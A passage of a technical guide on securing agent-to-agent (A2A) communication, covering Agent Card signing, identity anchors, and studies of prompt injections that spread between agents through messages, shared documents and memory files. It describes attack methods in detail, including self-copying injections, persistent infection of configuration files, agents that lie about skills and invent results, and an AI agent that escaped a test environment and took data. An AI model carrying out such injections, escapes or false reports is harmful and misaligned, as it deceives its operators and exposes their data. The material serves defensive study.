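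Researchers cannot easily tell how many sites follow OAuth's rules. The checks take place inside each company's software, so researchers have to test them one at a time, whereas anyone can look up a domain's DMARC policy.

A2A is more like OAuth than early email. Like OAuth, it requires encryption and login, and the gaps that A2ABreak found are in the finer rules about who may do what.

### How often optional protections get used

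The table's email figures come from Berezin and its domain name figures from APNIC. Its routing figures combine Hurricane Electric's count of signing with APNIC's measurement of checking.

| Protocol | Weakness shown | Repair specified | Current share in use | What moved adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | By 2001 | 2006 (SPF), 2007 (DKIM), 2015 (DMARC) | 46% of top domains publish DMARC; 22% enforce it (July 2026) | Rules set by Google and Yahoo, for publication only |
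| Domain names | 1995; much faster attack in 2008 | 2005 (DNSSEC) | 7% secure delegation; 36% validation (2025) | Automation at some national registries |
| Routing | 1997 | 2012 (RPKI) | 67% of routes signed (July 2026); 27% of measurement points filtered (February 2026) | Low-risk signing, and action by registries and large networks |
| Web login | 2016 | 2022 (provider identifier), 2025 (best-practice rules) | No comparable public count | Unclear; newer protocols such as MCP have adopted some of the rules |

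About half to two thirds of operators may eventually publish a security statement if doing so takes little effort and a powerful company or registry pushes for it. Only about a quarter go on to enforce or check one when a mistake could block legitimate traffic. A protection that needs every party along a path to take part may get almost no use. These estimates are rough because the four measurements count different things.

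For A2A, this suggests that signed Agent Cards will become common well before clients refuse unsigned ones. A partner that "supports" signed cards may still accept cards without a valid signature, so a company should ask what the partner's client does when a signature is missing or wrong, and then check by sending that client an altered card in a test environment.

The estimate could be too pessimistic, because these cases are well known partly for how slowly they went. Encrypted web browsing spread faster. From 2015 the non-profit service Let's Encrypt gave sites free certificates that software could renew, and browser makers began marking unencrypted pages as insecure. APNIC presents Let's Encrypt as the model for DNSSEC automation. A2A is in a good position to repeat this, because the large cloud platforms that include it could make strict checking the default.

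### Lessons from the IETF's own documents

Several of the IETF's numbered documents, called RFCs, look back on how protocols succeed and fail. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218, Thaler and Aboba, 2008) draws on case studies and concludes that a protocol does best at first if it meets a real need and benefits early adopters before everyone else joins. Good security seems to make little difference at this stage, but it matters later, when a popular protocol becomes an attractive target. Wi-Fi survived the flaws in its first encryption scheme because its designers could replace the scheme, whereas some early online games failed because they could not stop players from cheating.

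This explains why a protocol can spread widely with weak security, and it is mildly encouraging for A2A, which has a mechanism for extensions. Thaler and Aboba also advise that those who must deploy something should be those who gain most from it. Several of the repairs above do not meet this condition. A network that filters bad routes mainly protects the owners of other addresses, and an agent in the middle of a delegation chain would pass on identity mainly for the benefit of the agents and principals at either end.

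*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (RFC 3552; Rescorla and Korver, 2003) explains how to describe risk in an RFC. Every RFC must have a section on security, and in the past many of these sections were weak. The guidelines call for a threat model, which sets out what an attacker can do and which threats the design excludes. Readers of an agent specification can check whether it covers an attacker with a valid login, a case that A2ABreak had to supply itself.

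The third document, RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), revises the old advice to be conservative in what you send and liberal in what you accept. Tolerant software helped early networks work together, but Thomson and Schinazi argue that tolerating unexpected input is no longer always good practice, because the harm to compatibility builds up over time. They recommend actively maintaining both specifications and software to remove ambiguities.

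Servillo and colleagues describe how this harm spread on 20 May 2025, when a network sent out a routing message with a corrupted field. Cisco and Nokia routers discarded the field, as the standard for handling such errors requires. Juniper routers passed it on intact, and Arista routers that received it reset their connections. Within ten seconds there were more than 150,000 routing updates, and connections at Starlink, Disney and others repeatedly dropped and returned. RPKI could not have helped, because the information it checks was correct.

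Language models are much more tolerant than routers. Some people even took the old advice to mean that software should infer what the sender of an ambiguous message meant and act on that, and a model does this with almost any text it receives. Strict checks on the structure of an A2A message are still worthwhile, but they don't limit how the model interprets the sentences inside.

### KQML and FIPA-ACL

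The agent languages of the 1990s were meant to fix the meaning of messages in advance. In KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, each message had a label called a performative, such as "ask-one" to request a single answer. The idea came from speech act theory, the branch of philosophy that treats utterances as actions such as asking or promising. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a Swiss non-profit founded in 1996, developed a more formal successor, FIPA-ACL. Agents also needed a shared ontology, an agreed list of the things they could discuss and how those things were related.

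FIPA-ACL defined its performatives, or message types, partly by what the sender believed. An agent that sent an "inform" message was supposed to believe the statement and want the receiver to believe it too. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody outside an agent can check its beliefs, so nobody could test whether it complied with the standard. A2A has the same problem because its agents' execution is opaque. The specialist's report that a restart is necessary will look the same whether it is sincere, mistaken or false.

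FIPA's members included Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Sun Microsystems, and several software platforms implemented its standards, but the standards never won the commercial support FIPA had hoped for. The organisation dissolved in 2005, and a committee of the engineering association IEEE took over the work. These languages therefore offer little evidence about how security develops under heavy use. They do show that a long list of corporate members doesn't guarantee adoption, and the same applies to A2A's 150 supporting organisations. A2A avoids one of the main difficulties with these languages, the need for a shared ontology, because language models can work with ordinary text. But an ontology also restricted what a message could ask for, and free text removes that restriction.

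### Where the comparison breaks down

A2A has one important advantage over the older protocols: it makes encryption and login mandatory, using login standards that have been attacked and repaired for more than a decade. This makes it harder for a stranger on the network to forge a message from the specialist than it was to forge an early email or routing message.

The larger difference is in what happens after a genuine message arrives. Suppose every protection in this section worked perfectly in the checkout example. DNSSEC would give the orchestrator the specialist's correct address, and RPKI would help keep its traffic from being diverted to an impostor's network. OAuth would confirm the specialist's token was valid, and a signature like DKIM's would prove that nobody had altered its message. The specialist could still recommend restarting the payment service with the fraud checks off,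 because its model had read the sentence planted in the shop's log.

Rescorla and Korver write that most internet security assumes an attacker may control the connection but not the computers at each end. The specialist's computer meets that assumption in the usual sense, since nobody has broken into it or stolen its password. But its model is following an attacker's instruction, and the encrypted connection delivers the result intact.

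Email is the closest precedent, because it also carries free text to a reader who may act on it. Authentication did not end the need to filter spam. Google requires senders to use SPF and DKIM, and also to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.3%. Authentication helps by tying complaints to a domain that the sender can't easily disown. Agents could build reputations in a similar way, but Gmail's system depends on people noticing unwanted mail and reporting it. A model that follows a planted instruction has usually failed to distinguish it from a legitimate one, so the agent would not report it.

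Better authentication may also change what attackers try. Servillo and colleagues argue that as more networks check where routes start, attackers gain less from hijacking and relatively more from attacks that nobody checks for. They base this on economic reasoning, without evidence of attackers' intentions, and acknowledge that they may be overstating the risk. If the same reasoning applies to agents, stronger login rules will make planted instructions and misleading advice relatively more attractive.

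Rescorla and Korver write that protecting a system when one end is compromised is "extraordinarily difficult", but that designers can limit the damage. For the shop, that means deciding in advance what the orchestrator may do on the specialist's advice alone, even if the specialist has proved its identity.

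## Checking an agent's identity and its claimed skills

Before the shop decides how far to rely on the specialist's advice, someone has to decide whether to contact the specialist. Often the only evidence is the Agent Card, which the specialist's own operator wrote. It helps to check separately who published the card, who is calling, and whether the agent can do what the card claims, because confirming one is little evidence for the others. A company can sign its card correctly and still lie about the agent's skills, and a server can't tell from a genuine card who has just connected to it.

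For each question, the shop needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent it is checking, and a rule for what to do when that evidence is missing.

### Who published the card

A publisher signs a card with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the card hasn't changed since it was signed. Signing and checking take five steps.

1. **Put the card in canonical form.** A card is written in JSON, a common text format, and a signature covers its exact bytes. Two programs can write the same card with the fields in a different order, as Docs.rs' *car-a2a 0.6.0* explains for software in Rust and Python. Both sides therefore apply a standard, RFC 8785, that fixes the order, spacing and number format. A2A also requires them to leave out fields that hold only default values, except those that its specification marks as required or optional.
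2. **Sign it.** The publisher's software computes a signature over the canonical text. It attaches the signature to the card with a short header that names the algorithm and the key.
3. **Get the public key from a source trusted beforehand.** This could be a list of keys that the shop compiled when it signed contracts with its suppliers.
4. **Verify the signature.** The client rebuilds the canonical text and checks the signature against it, allowing only algorithms on its own list. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, warns against accepting whatever algorithm the card names, because attackers can exploit that choice.
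5. **Check that the key has not expired or been revoked.** If a thief copies the private key, the thief's signatures will pass step 4 just as the publisher's do.

Developers can easily miss the last step. AG2's sample code returns the same stored key for every card. This keeps out keys supplied by an attacker, but it would not show that the publisher had revoked its own key.

The header can also include a web address, labelled "jku", from which a client can download the public key. The Agentic AI Foundation guide for builders describes a production verifier that fetches the key this way. An attacker could copy the specialist's card, replace the service address with their own, sign the result with a new key and publish that key at a "jku" address they control. A client that follows the address would download the attacker's key, and the signature would pass, because the check shows only that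 whoever signed the card also chose the key.

This is the gap in key trust that A2ABreak found. Lotfi and colleagues propose skill attestations and would require clients to take the keys for them from sources the clients have configured themselves, never from a "jku" address in the card. A less strict client could follow the address only if it is on a domain the client already associates with the publisher, so an attacker would need to control that domain.

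TLS, the standard for encrypted web connections, already shows the orchestrator which domain served the card. But according to AG2, TLS authenticates only the connection, while a signature stays with the card when someone stores it or passes it through a registry. A signature adds less when the orchestrator fetches the card directly from the specialist's domain. Even then, an intruder on the web server could replace the card but could not sign the replacement, provided the company keeps its signing key elsewhere.

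AG2's verifier is stricter than A2A requires. Once a developer turns it on, it rejects every unsigned card, because an attacker could otherwise defeat the check by deleting the signature. It also checks cards from registries and the fuller "extended" card that some agents provide after login. A publisher that is changing keys can sign a card with both the old and new keys, and the verifier accepts the card if either signature is valid. An attacker who has stolen the old key can therefore forge cards until clients stop trusting that key.

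### Who is calling

On 30 October 2026, an intruder downloaded many sales records from WorkOS, which sells login and identity software. According to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, the intruder was an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. WorkOS did not trace the agent's owner. Investigators could match the evidence to the logs only after the researcher read the company's first notice and took responsibility.

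A naming standard alone would not have prevented this, since an escaped agent has no reason to identify itself. The standard would help only if servers refused unidentified callers.

Most encrypted connections identify the server but not the client, which then logs in with a credential such as a bearer token. Anyone who steals the token can use it. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) recommends mutual TLS, in which each side proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. The receiving agent then knows which client has connected before it processes any of the message.

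For the wider web, the IETF has formed the Web Bot Auth working group. Its announcement, IETF's *WG Action*, describes automated clients whose operators want to prove which company or product the clients belong to, partly so that impersonators can't damage their reputation. Such proof identifies the company that runs the client but not the engineer who asked for the work.

### Can the agent do what it claims

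The skills listed on an Agent Card are just text written by the operator. Lotfi and colleagues describe how a malicious agent can exploit this without breaking any A2A rules. In the checkout example, an operator with no relevant ability publishes a card that says its agent can diagnose slow payment systems. The orchestrator selects the agent based on that description, logs in and sends performance data that includes customers' orders. The agent copies the data, invents a diagnosis and marks the task COMPLETED. No error appears, and the orchestrator may pass the invented diagnosis to other agents.

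A signed card would not stop this attack, because the signature would only confirm that the operator had published the false description.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party vouch for each skill. The third party would sign a statement linking the skill to the agent's identity and signing key for a limited period. A client would have to verify the statement before delegating any task that is sensitive under its own policy. A2A could adopt this as an extension without changing its core.

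Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that such an attestation cannot show what the agent does when it runs. An agent might diagnose checkouts very well and still keep a copy of the data. Its operator could also replace the model the day after the test. Budzyn and colleagues describe this as a "rug pull", in which an agent earns approval and later turns malicious. They recommend approving one exact version of the software and reviewing each update. That works for software the shop runs itself, but under A2A's opaque execution the shop cannot see which version the specialist is running. The attestation proposal also does not specify who the attesters would be or what tests they would run.

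*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme, in which an agent's identity card would carry separate signatures for its developer, code package, operator and setting. Each skill would be a credential signed by the skill's distributor and tied to that one agent, so that another agent couldn't present it. This addresses a weakness of ordinary certificates, which link a key to a domain name but don't show who built the agent or what code it runs. But InterSAGE is a position paper and reports no deployment. A distributor's signature also shows where a skill came from, not whether it is any good. Cisco, cited in the paper, found that 26% of the agent skills it analysed contained security vulnerabilities.

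Until attesters exist, the shop will probably get its best evidence by testing the specialist itself, using altered data from an old incident whose cause the shop knows. A dishonest operator could still pass the test and misuse real data later, so the shop should also limit the data it sends.

### Four ways to anchor an identity

Checking a signature or certificate always depends on a key or name that the checker already trusts. Companies can establish this initial trust in four main ways, which they can combine.

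The simplest way to check an agent's identity is through its domain name. A client that knows a specialist agent's domain can find its agent card and check the server's certificate, even if the two companies have had no earlier contact. DNS-AID, a project that the Linux Foundation (2026) launched on 27 May, adds a DNS record for each agent. A client can then look an agent up by name, search by capability or crawl a domain's index of agents, according to Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS*. DNSSEC protects the records, but few domains use it. Budzyn and colleagues warn that names can also mislead, because an orchestrator's language model may treat an agent with a similar name as equivalent to the real one, or even prefer it.

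AGNTCY's identity service can register each agent with its own credentials in a company's identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, which already manages employees' logins. This works well inside one company. To call a partner's agent, however, someone has to register a client in the partner's system, exchange a secret and maintain it, for every partner and every agent.

AGNTCY also issues an Agent Badge, a verifiable credential. This is a signed statement that anyone can check against the issuer's key, even without an earlier relationship. Each agent has an identifier, which may be decentralised, linked to a record of its public keys. The badge contains the agent's full definition, which for an A2A agent is an exact copy of the Agent Card. AGNTCY cautions that a valid badge shows where the definition came from, and that whether to trust the issuer is a separate decision. If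 the card lists a false skill, the badge will include it too.

Client metadata documents, which MCP already recommends for registering clients, avoid this repeated work. The partner's login server fetches the calling agent's public keys from the agent's web address, so the two companies don't have to exchange a secret first. The specification for these documents is still an IETF draft.

| Anchor | Who must be trusted | Use between companies | Privacy cost |
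|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Domain registries, DNS operators and certificate issuers | Good, if the client knows the right name | Outsiders may be able to list a company's agents |
| Identity provider | The provider and the company's administrators | Poor without separate registration for each partner | Little is public, but the provider can see logins |
| Decentralised identifier and badge | The badge's issuer and whoever publishes the keys | Good in principle, if both companies accept the issuer | A published badge exposes the whole card |
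| Client metadata document | Whoever controls the domain and its web server | Good for identifying callers | The client's details and keys are public |

Revocation can be slow in any of these systems. In the design by Budzyn and colleagues, which keeps identifiers on a shared ledger, a revoked agent cannot renew its short-lived certificate but can keep using the current one until it expires. Revocation takes effect immediately only if the other party checks the ledger at every connection.

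Publicly listing every skill also shows competitors and attackers what a company's agents can do. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft proposal, would let an agent disclose only the parts of its signed card that are relevant to a given interaction. For example, the shop might see the specialist's diagnostic skill but not the skills it offers to banks. The client still has to trust whoever signed the card.

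A domain name and a client metadata document need the least preparation for a first contact between two companies. Together they identify both parties, and an attester could later add evidence about skills.

### Discovery standards since July 2026

The IETF's work on discovery is called DAWN. In July, IETF's *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (dawn)* listed twelve related drafts. The minutes of a meeting in Vienna on 21 July (IETF, 2026) record a dispute about the work's scope. Usama Sardar objected that leaving out trust "does not make much sense" because some agents found across the internet might be malicious. Éric Vyncke, the director responsible for the meeting, insisted on a narrow scope so that a working group could finish something. Eric Rescorla, a co-author of the IETF's guidelines on security sections, called discovery at internet scale implausible.

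The narrow version was adopted. The steering group began reviewing a draft charter in August, and IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) lists the charter as approved and the group as active on 22 October. The renamed group will specify how a client obtains minimal public information about an agent, such as its address and protocol, and how to protect that information against alteration. Its work covers agents on a local network, within a single organisation, or between parties that already have a trust relationship. Identity management, trust evaluation, capability catalogues and internet-wide search are out of scope for now.

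This partly answers Sardar's objection, because clients will not use DAWN to pick strangers from the whole internet. But it also means DAWN will not help the shop judge a specialist it has never dealt with. Steven Mih raised a different problem in Vienna, that many existing agents have no domain name.

Other groups are working on identity itself. The Agent Name Service (ANS), which began at the domain registrar GoDaddy, became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November. It links an agent's domain name to certificates and to a transparency log, a record designed to make any later tampering visible. Sugue (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation launches Agent Name Service for AI* that the ANS specification also covers monitoring for unauthorised changes and how agents authenticate each other. The project's own page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the published specifications as drafts.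 According to CircleID, a Cloud Security Alliance review found in June that the reference software used mock cryptography for demonstration. A company should therefore check what any ANS product it buys verifies.

DNSid, a narrower rival from the registry operator Identity Digital, has the owner publish one signed record under the agent's name. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* explains that the record should keep the responsible party traceable even after the key or the domain's owner changes. Verisign, which runs .com, has proposed two new types of DNS record for finding agents. These companies have relevant experience and also earn money from domain names.

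Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication between the two bodies' work than one might expect. The DNS proposals overlap more, and it is too early to build a system that depends on any one of them becoming the standard.

### Vetting the specialist

The shop can put the checks in order so that no confidential data leaves before they are complete.

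1. Write down which publishers, keys and algorithms the orchestrator may accept, and what it should do if a key is revoked. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, calls this a trust policy and notes that a mathematically valid signature is not enough without one.
2. Take the specialist's domain from a contract or another known source, not from a search result. Fetch the card there and verify it with the stored key. Then confirm that the service address in the card belongs to the specialist.
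3. Look for a current attestation of the diagnostic skill from a party the shop trusts. If there is none, run the test with the old incident.
4. Connect with mutual TLS, and send response times without customers' names or orders.
5. If the specialist will send notifications to the shop, authenticate the sender of each one before acting on it.
6. Keep a copy of the approved card. Repeat the review if the skills, address, login method or signing key changes.

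In AGNTCY's version of this scenario, the orchestrator checks the card's signature, looks up the agent's keys and verifies its badge. These checks thoroughly verify the publisher's identity, but the badge's description of the agent's capabilities comes from the publisher, so step 3 is still necessary.

The following signs should stop the process or reopen an earlier approval.

| Sign | What may be wrong | What to do |
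|---|---|---|
| A card that used to be signed arrives unsigned | Someone removed the signature, or the publisher changed its settings | Stop and ask the publisher through a known contact |
| The signature is valid only with a key from an address in the card | The signer has vouched for itself | Get the key from another source |
| The signing key matches a published test key | Anyone can sign as this publisher | Reject the card until the publisher replaces the key |
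| The domain differs slightly from a known one | An impostor is using a similar name | Compare it with the contract, character by character |
| The skills or address changed after approval | The agent is no longer the one the shop reviewed | Repeat the review |
| A caller has valid credentials but no identifiable owner | Nobody can be held responsible for its actions | Suspend its access |
| The diagnosis conflicts with the shop's own measurements | The specialist is mistaken or has invented results | Send no more data until someone has investigated |

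The test-key problem is specific enough for software to detect. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, the documentation for a website-checking service, lists a check for it.

Some failures are accidental, such as when two programs treat default values differently in step 1 of signing. They can be hard to diagnose because AG2 gives the same message, "No valid signature found", for an altered card, an unknown key and a forbidden algorithm. An engineer can tell these causes apart in a test environment by changing one setting at a time. In production, the orchestrator should refuse the card and not retry, since a forged or misconfigured card will fail again.

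## Limiting the spread of injected instructions between agents

A specialist agent can pass every check of its identity and skills and still send the shop an attacker's instruction. In the checkout example, the sentence planted in the shop's error log influences the specialist's diagnosis, and the orchestrator receives the diagnosis as ordinary content from an authenticated partner.

### Relay, self-copying text and persistent infection

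In the simplest form of propagation, a relay, the planted text affects one agent's output, and that output misleads the next agent. If the orchestrator restarts the payment service on the specialist's advice, the attack has succeeded, even if the specialist never passed on the planted sentence itself.

Self-copying injections include an instruction to reproduce their own text, so each agent that follows them exposes others. OpenAI found such injections in June 2026 while training GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes an email with a hidden request to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message at the end. An assistant that complied sent the same request to the next reader. In another case, a model followed a series of apparently relevant Slack messages and forwarded the injected one. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross,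 2026) reports that OpenAI observed no impact outside simulated tool calls.

An infection persists if the agent saves the injected text somewhere that its software later loads into the model's context, such as a memory file or a task list. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) divides this process into three events: the agent writes text that an attacker has influenced, the model rereads it later, and the agent then takes a high-risk action. Some agents reread their task list on a schedule, so the attacker needs no further contact with them. In three open-source agent frameworks, Zha and Wang found 31 storage places where an infection could persist.

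Zha and Wang argue that reading untrusted text threatens an agent's integrity, because the text can change what the agent does next. Security engineers usually see reading as a threat to secrecy and writing as the main threat to integrity. The difference matters for A2A because an agent may keep injected instructions it read during a Task, even after the Task reaches a terminal state and accepts no more messages.

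### What a shared protocol changes

A shared protocol lets an infected agent reach more peers. With A2A, the specialist can contact any agent whose card it can find and that accepts its login, not just the companies for which someone has written a connector.

Uniform formats also save the attacker some work, because text that fits into one A2A message fits into all of them. This change is smaller than it seems, because Zha and Wang's attack crossed three hops between different frameworks through shared messaging channels without being adapted to each framework.

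The third change is misplaced trust. Authentication shows who sent a message, but a developer may treat it as a reason to let the model act on the contents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent can affect a whole network through the trust between peers. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that messages from malicious agents often lack the usual marks of an attack and can look the same as harmless ones.

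A model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and the protocol does not change that. Each company, not the protocol, decides what its own agents save or forward. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that no company can control the whole system once several deploy agents in a shared environment. The shop can make its orchestrator harder to infect, but it can't inspect or clean the specialist's memory.

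### A simple model of spread

A short formula shows why the number of peers matters. The values here are illustrative and do not come from measurements.

R = k × q × p

R is the average number of other agents that each infected agent infects. An infected agent contacts k peers and passes the injected text to each with probability q. A peer that receives the text adopts it and begins to spread it with probability p.

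If q × p is 0.05, the threshold of R = 1 lies at 20 peers. With 8 peers, R is 0.4, and the spread dies out after reaching fewer than two agents on average, including the first. With 40 peers, R is 2, so each infected agent infects two more on average, and the infection can grow. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *Mind Viruses*: if each meeting has a given probability of infecting the other agent, an infection tends to grow once the number of other agents each one meets exceeds one divided by that probability.

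The model assumes that all agents are alike and that uninfected peers never run out. But some agents have far more contacts than others, and companies that use the same language model probably share its weaknesses. The model also ignores changes in the text as agents reword it, repeated attempts to infect the same agent, and people who notice the problem and clean up. Because R is an average, an infection with an R of 2 can still die out early by chance.

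A low R gives no protection against a relay. The attacker in the checkout example needs to mislead only one orchestrator, so the shop could suffer the full damage from an attack that never spreads further.

### Experiments with real agent software

*Prompt Infection*, a 2024 paper by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, showed that injected text can spread between language models through direct messages. Later experiments gave agents memory, files and tools. Two of these experiments used OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents that has more than 40,000 active instances.

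*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an unmodified March 2026 version of OpenClaw on a closed network, where several agents communicated through a simulated message channel. The researchers infected the first agent themselves and then let the agents act alone. The attack reached the next agent through a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace or a direct message. A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the attack text in its main configuration file, carried out the attacker's command after a restart, and later included the text in a reply to a routine message.

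The experiment comprised 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of the three routes, three commands and five models. The attack succeeded in 63% of them, with rates from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Attacks through add-ons succeeded in 82% of trials, and attacks through direct messages, the route most like an A2A exchange, succeeded in 55%. Allowing an infected agent up to three attempts on each victim raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. In a separate test of 90 infections, no agent had removed the text after five restarts.

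Zhang and colleagues also tested chains of up to five hops. The infection spread 4.8 hops on average through add-ons but only 3.0 through direct messages, because each model reworded the message and the injected instructions gradually became vaguer. A2A messages can also carry files, and instructions in a file would not become vaguer if agents forwarded it unchanged.

The projections in *AgentWorm* should be treated with more caution than its trial results. The researchers multiplied the 84% success rate by five contacts to get an R of 4.2, and concluded that an infection could reach most of OpenClaw's 40,000 instances within seven or eight rounds of contact. But they assumed the number of contacts rather than measuring it. They acknowledge that real channels are full of other messages, and that people may notice a strange request to change a configuration file, so an attack would spread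 more slowly outside the laboratory.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) used OpenClaw assistants that could not contact each other. Each assistant belonged to a different simulated user, and the users exchanged ordinary documents. The attacker planted text in one document. An assistant that followed this text saved an instruction in its memory to send every new document to the attacker's server. The server inserted a fresh copy of the text into each document, so rewording did not weaken the attack.

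The researchers ran 36 simulated workflows twice on each of four models. The infection passed from the first assistant to a second in 57% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and 93% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It reached a fourth hop in 24% of runs with Luna and 76% with DeepSeek. Blocking A2A would not have prevented the spread, because the text travelled in files that people shared for their own reasons.

These runs also provide rough measurements to compare with the formula. An assistant that read an infected document adopted the attacker's goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Clean assistants encountered infected documents in 18% to 55% of their reads. In larger runs with 30 assistants, each assistant infected early infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, but 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions.

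### Experiments in simulated teams

Papadopoulos and colleagues built two simulations to test whether conversation alone could spread an idea. In the first, six coding agents shared a project. One started with instructions to spread a belief, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI. It could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end of the simulation.

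Harmless beliefs spread more easily than harmful ones. The AI-supremacy text infected agents based on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Beliefs also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass them on to the rest.

In the second simulation, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. The planted texts called for an action, in one case running an install script from an unknown source. Infected agents that had saved the text in a file loaded into their system prompt infected their next partner in 55% of meetings. The rate was 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere, because they often never mentioned it. Agents with tasks of their own also spread the text less, mainly because they worked on those tasks instead of sending it.

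When Zhang and colleagues tested their worm with Kimi-K2.5, add-ons that collected information about the computer worked in 74% of trials, compared with 40% for those that fetched further commands from the attacker. This difference casts doubt on their claim that the worm's success did not depend on what the attacker's command did. It fits better with the finding in *Mind Viruses* that harmful content spreads less readily.

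ACIArena measures how injected instructions spread within a team of agents. Its 1,356 test cases combine 28 attacks with tasks in mathematics, coding, science and medicine. An and colleagues ran them on six well-known multi-agent systems, with one malicious agent in the team. On coding tasks with GPT-4o-mini, attacks meant to hijack the task succeeded in 20% of cases in CAMEL and in every case in MetaGPT. CAMEL solved only 14% of the coding tasks even without an attack, so its lower rate may reflect a failure to carry out the attacker's instructions rather than better security. The models are old, so the comparison between systems is more useful than the absolute rates.

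None of these experiments used A2A, and none showed an infection spreading between companies. The nearest evidence from a public network comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts there that carried prompt injections within 72 hours. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading text in real activity on Moltbook, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. Their own method for creating such text also failed on a local copy of the site, partly because unrelated posts diluted the message. It worked moderately well only after they added a conventional computer virus that overwrote the agent's files.

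### Marking peer content as data

The easiest defence is to tell the model to treat anything from another agent as data, not as an instruction. This is meant to lower p, the chance that the receiver adopts the text. Experiments have produced very different results.

In ACIArena, An and colleagues tested three defenses: putting markers around outside text, repeating the original task after that text, and their own method, which cuts each agent's working material down to what the task needs. The table gives their results for hijacking attacks on coding tasks. AutoGen and MetaGPT are two of the six systems in the study, and "tasks solved" refers to runs without an attack.

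| Defence | AutoGen: attacks that succeeded | AutoGen: tasks solved | MetaGPT: attacks that succeeded | MetaGPT: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 58% | 79% | 58% |
| Markers around outside text | 96% | 56% | 67% | 19% |
| Repeating the task afterwards | 80% | 67% | 10% | 51% |
| Cutting material to what the task needs | 8% | 52% | 0% | 44% |

The figures for tasks solved are uncertain by between 5 and 13 percentage points, so only the larger changes are meaningful. Markers barely helped AutoGen, and they reduced MetaGPT's ability to solve tasks far more than they improved its safety. Repeating the task protected MetaGPT well against hijacking, but it raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks from 60% to 72%. An and colleagues explain that these attacks hide inside the legitimate task, so repeating the task reinforces them.

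Zhang and colleagues tested written rules taken from the OpenClaw community. Without any rules, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials on the four models in this test. General advice to be careful lowered this to 55%, and a rule to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53%. A more specific rule against changing configuration files at a stranger's request lowered it to 37%.

In *Mind Viruses*, by contrast, a short paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all infections. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop new texts to defeat it, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the text that had infected them.

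The two studies used different models and different attacks, which probably explains much of the gap. The texts in *Mind Viruses* had to persuade an agent in conversation, and the warning described exactly that kind of text. In *AgentWorm*, the attacker's instructions often ended up in the same file as the protective rule. The model then treated both as equally authoritative and tended to follow whichever gave more detailed steps. A warning adds almost no overhead, so the shop should include one, but it shouldn't rely on it to protect the payment service.

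### Separating planning from reading

A stronger approach prevents outside text from determining which actions the agent takes. One model receives only the engineer's request and writes the plan: get a diagnosis, compare it with the shop's own measurements, then ask her about a restart. A second model, which has no tools, reads the specialist's answer and extracts the facts the plan needs. The planted sentence may still corrupt those facts, but it can't add a step to the plan.

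An and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this kind of system design holds up better than defences that rely on the model's judgement. That work dealt almost entirely with single agents, and ACIArena did not test the design on teams. In the checkout example, the design makes the agent less useful because diagnosis often depends on unexpected findings, and an agent that fixes its plan in advance can't follow them up without asking for a new plan.

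Typed messages apply a similar idea to the connection itself. A2A messages can carry structured data, so the orchestrator could accept only a cause from a fixed list, the name of a service that the shop runs, and a few measurements. None of these fields could carry self-copying text. Adding a free-text comment field would undo much of the benefit if the orchestrator's model read it.

None of these studies measured typed messages between companies. The closest result is in the last row of the table, because cutting material down to what the task needs also removes room for hidden instructions. With that method, 83% of AutoGen attacks meant to spoil the work still succeeded. Typed messages can also carry false information, since "restart required" is a valid value even when it is untrue. They also can't express a cause that is missing from the list of allowed values.

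### Protecting memory and configuration files

Preventing an agent from saving injected instructions stops persistent infection, even if the model has followed them once. OpenClaw has a sandbox setting that runs the agent's tools in a temporary environment, so changes to the configuration file disappear when the session ends. With the sandbox on, Zhang and colleagues' attack never succeeded. The agent also can no longer make lasting, legitimate changes to its own configuration, a drawback that they did not measure.

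Restricting which commands the agent could run brought the attack's overall success rate to zero, because the attacker's command no longer ran. But 75% of agents still saved the injected text and 70% still passed it on, so an operator who checked only for harmful commands would have missed the spread.

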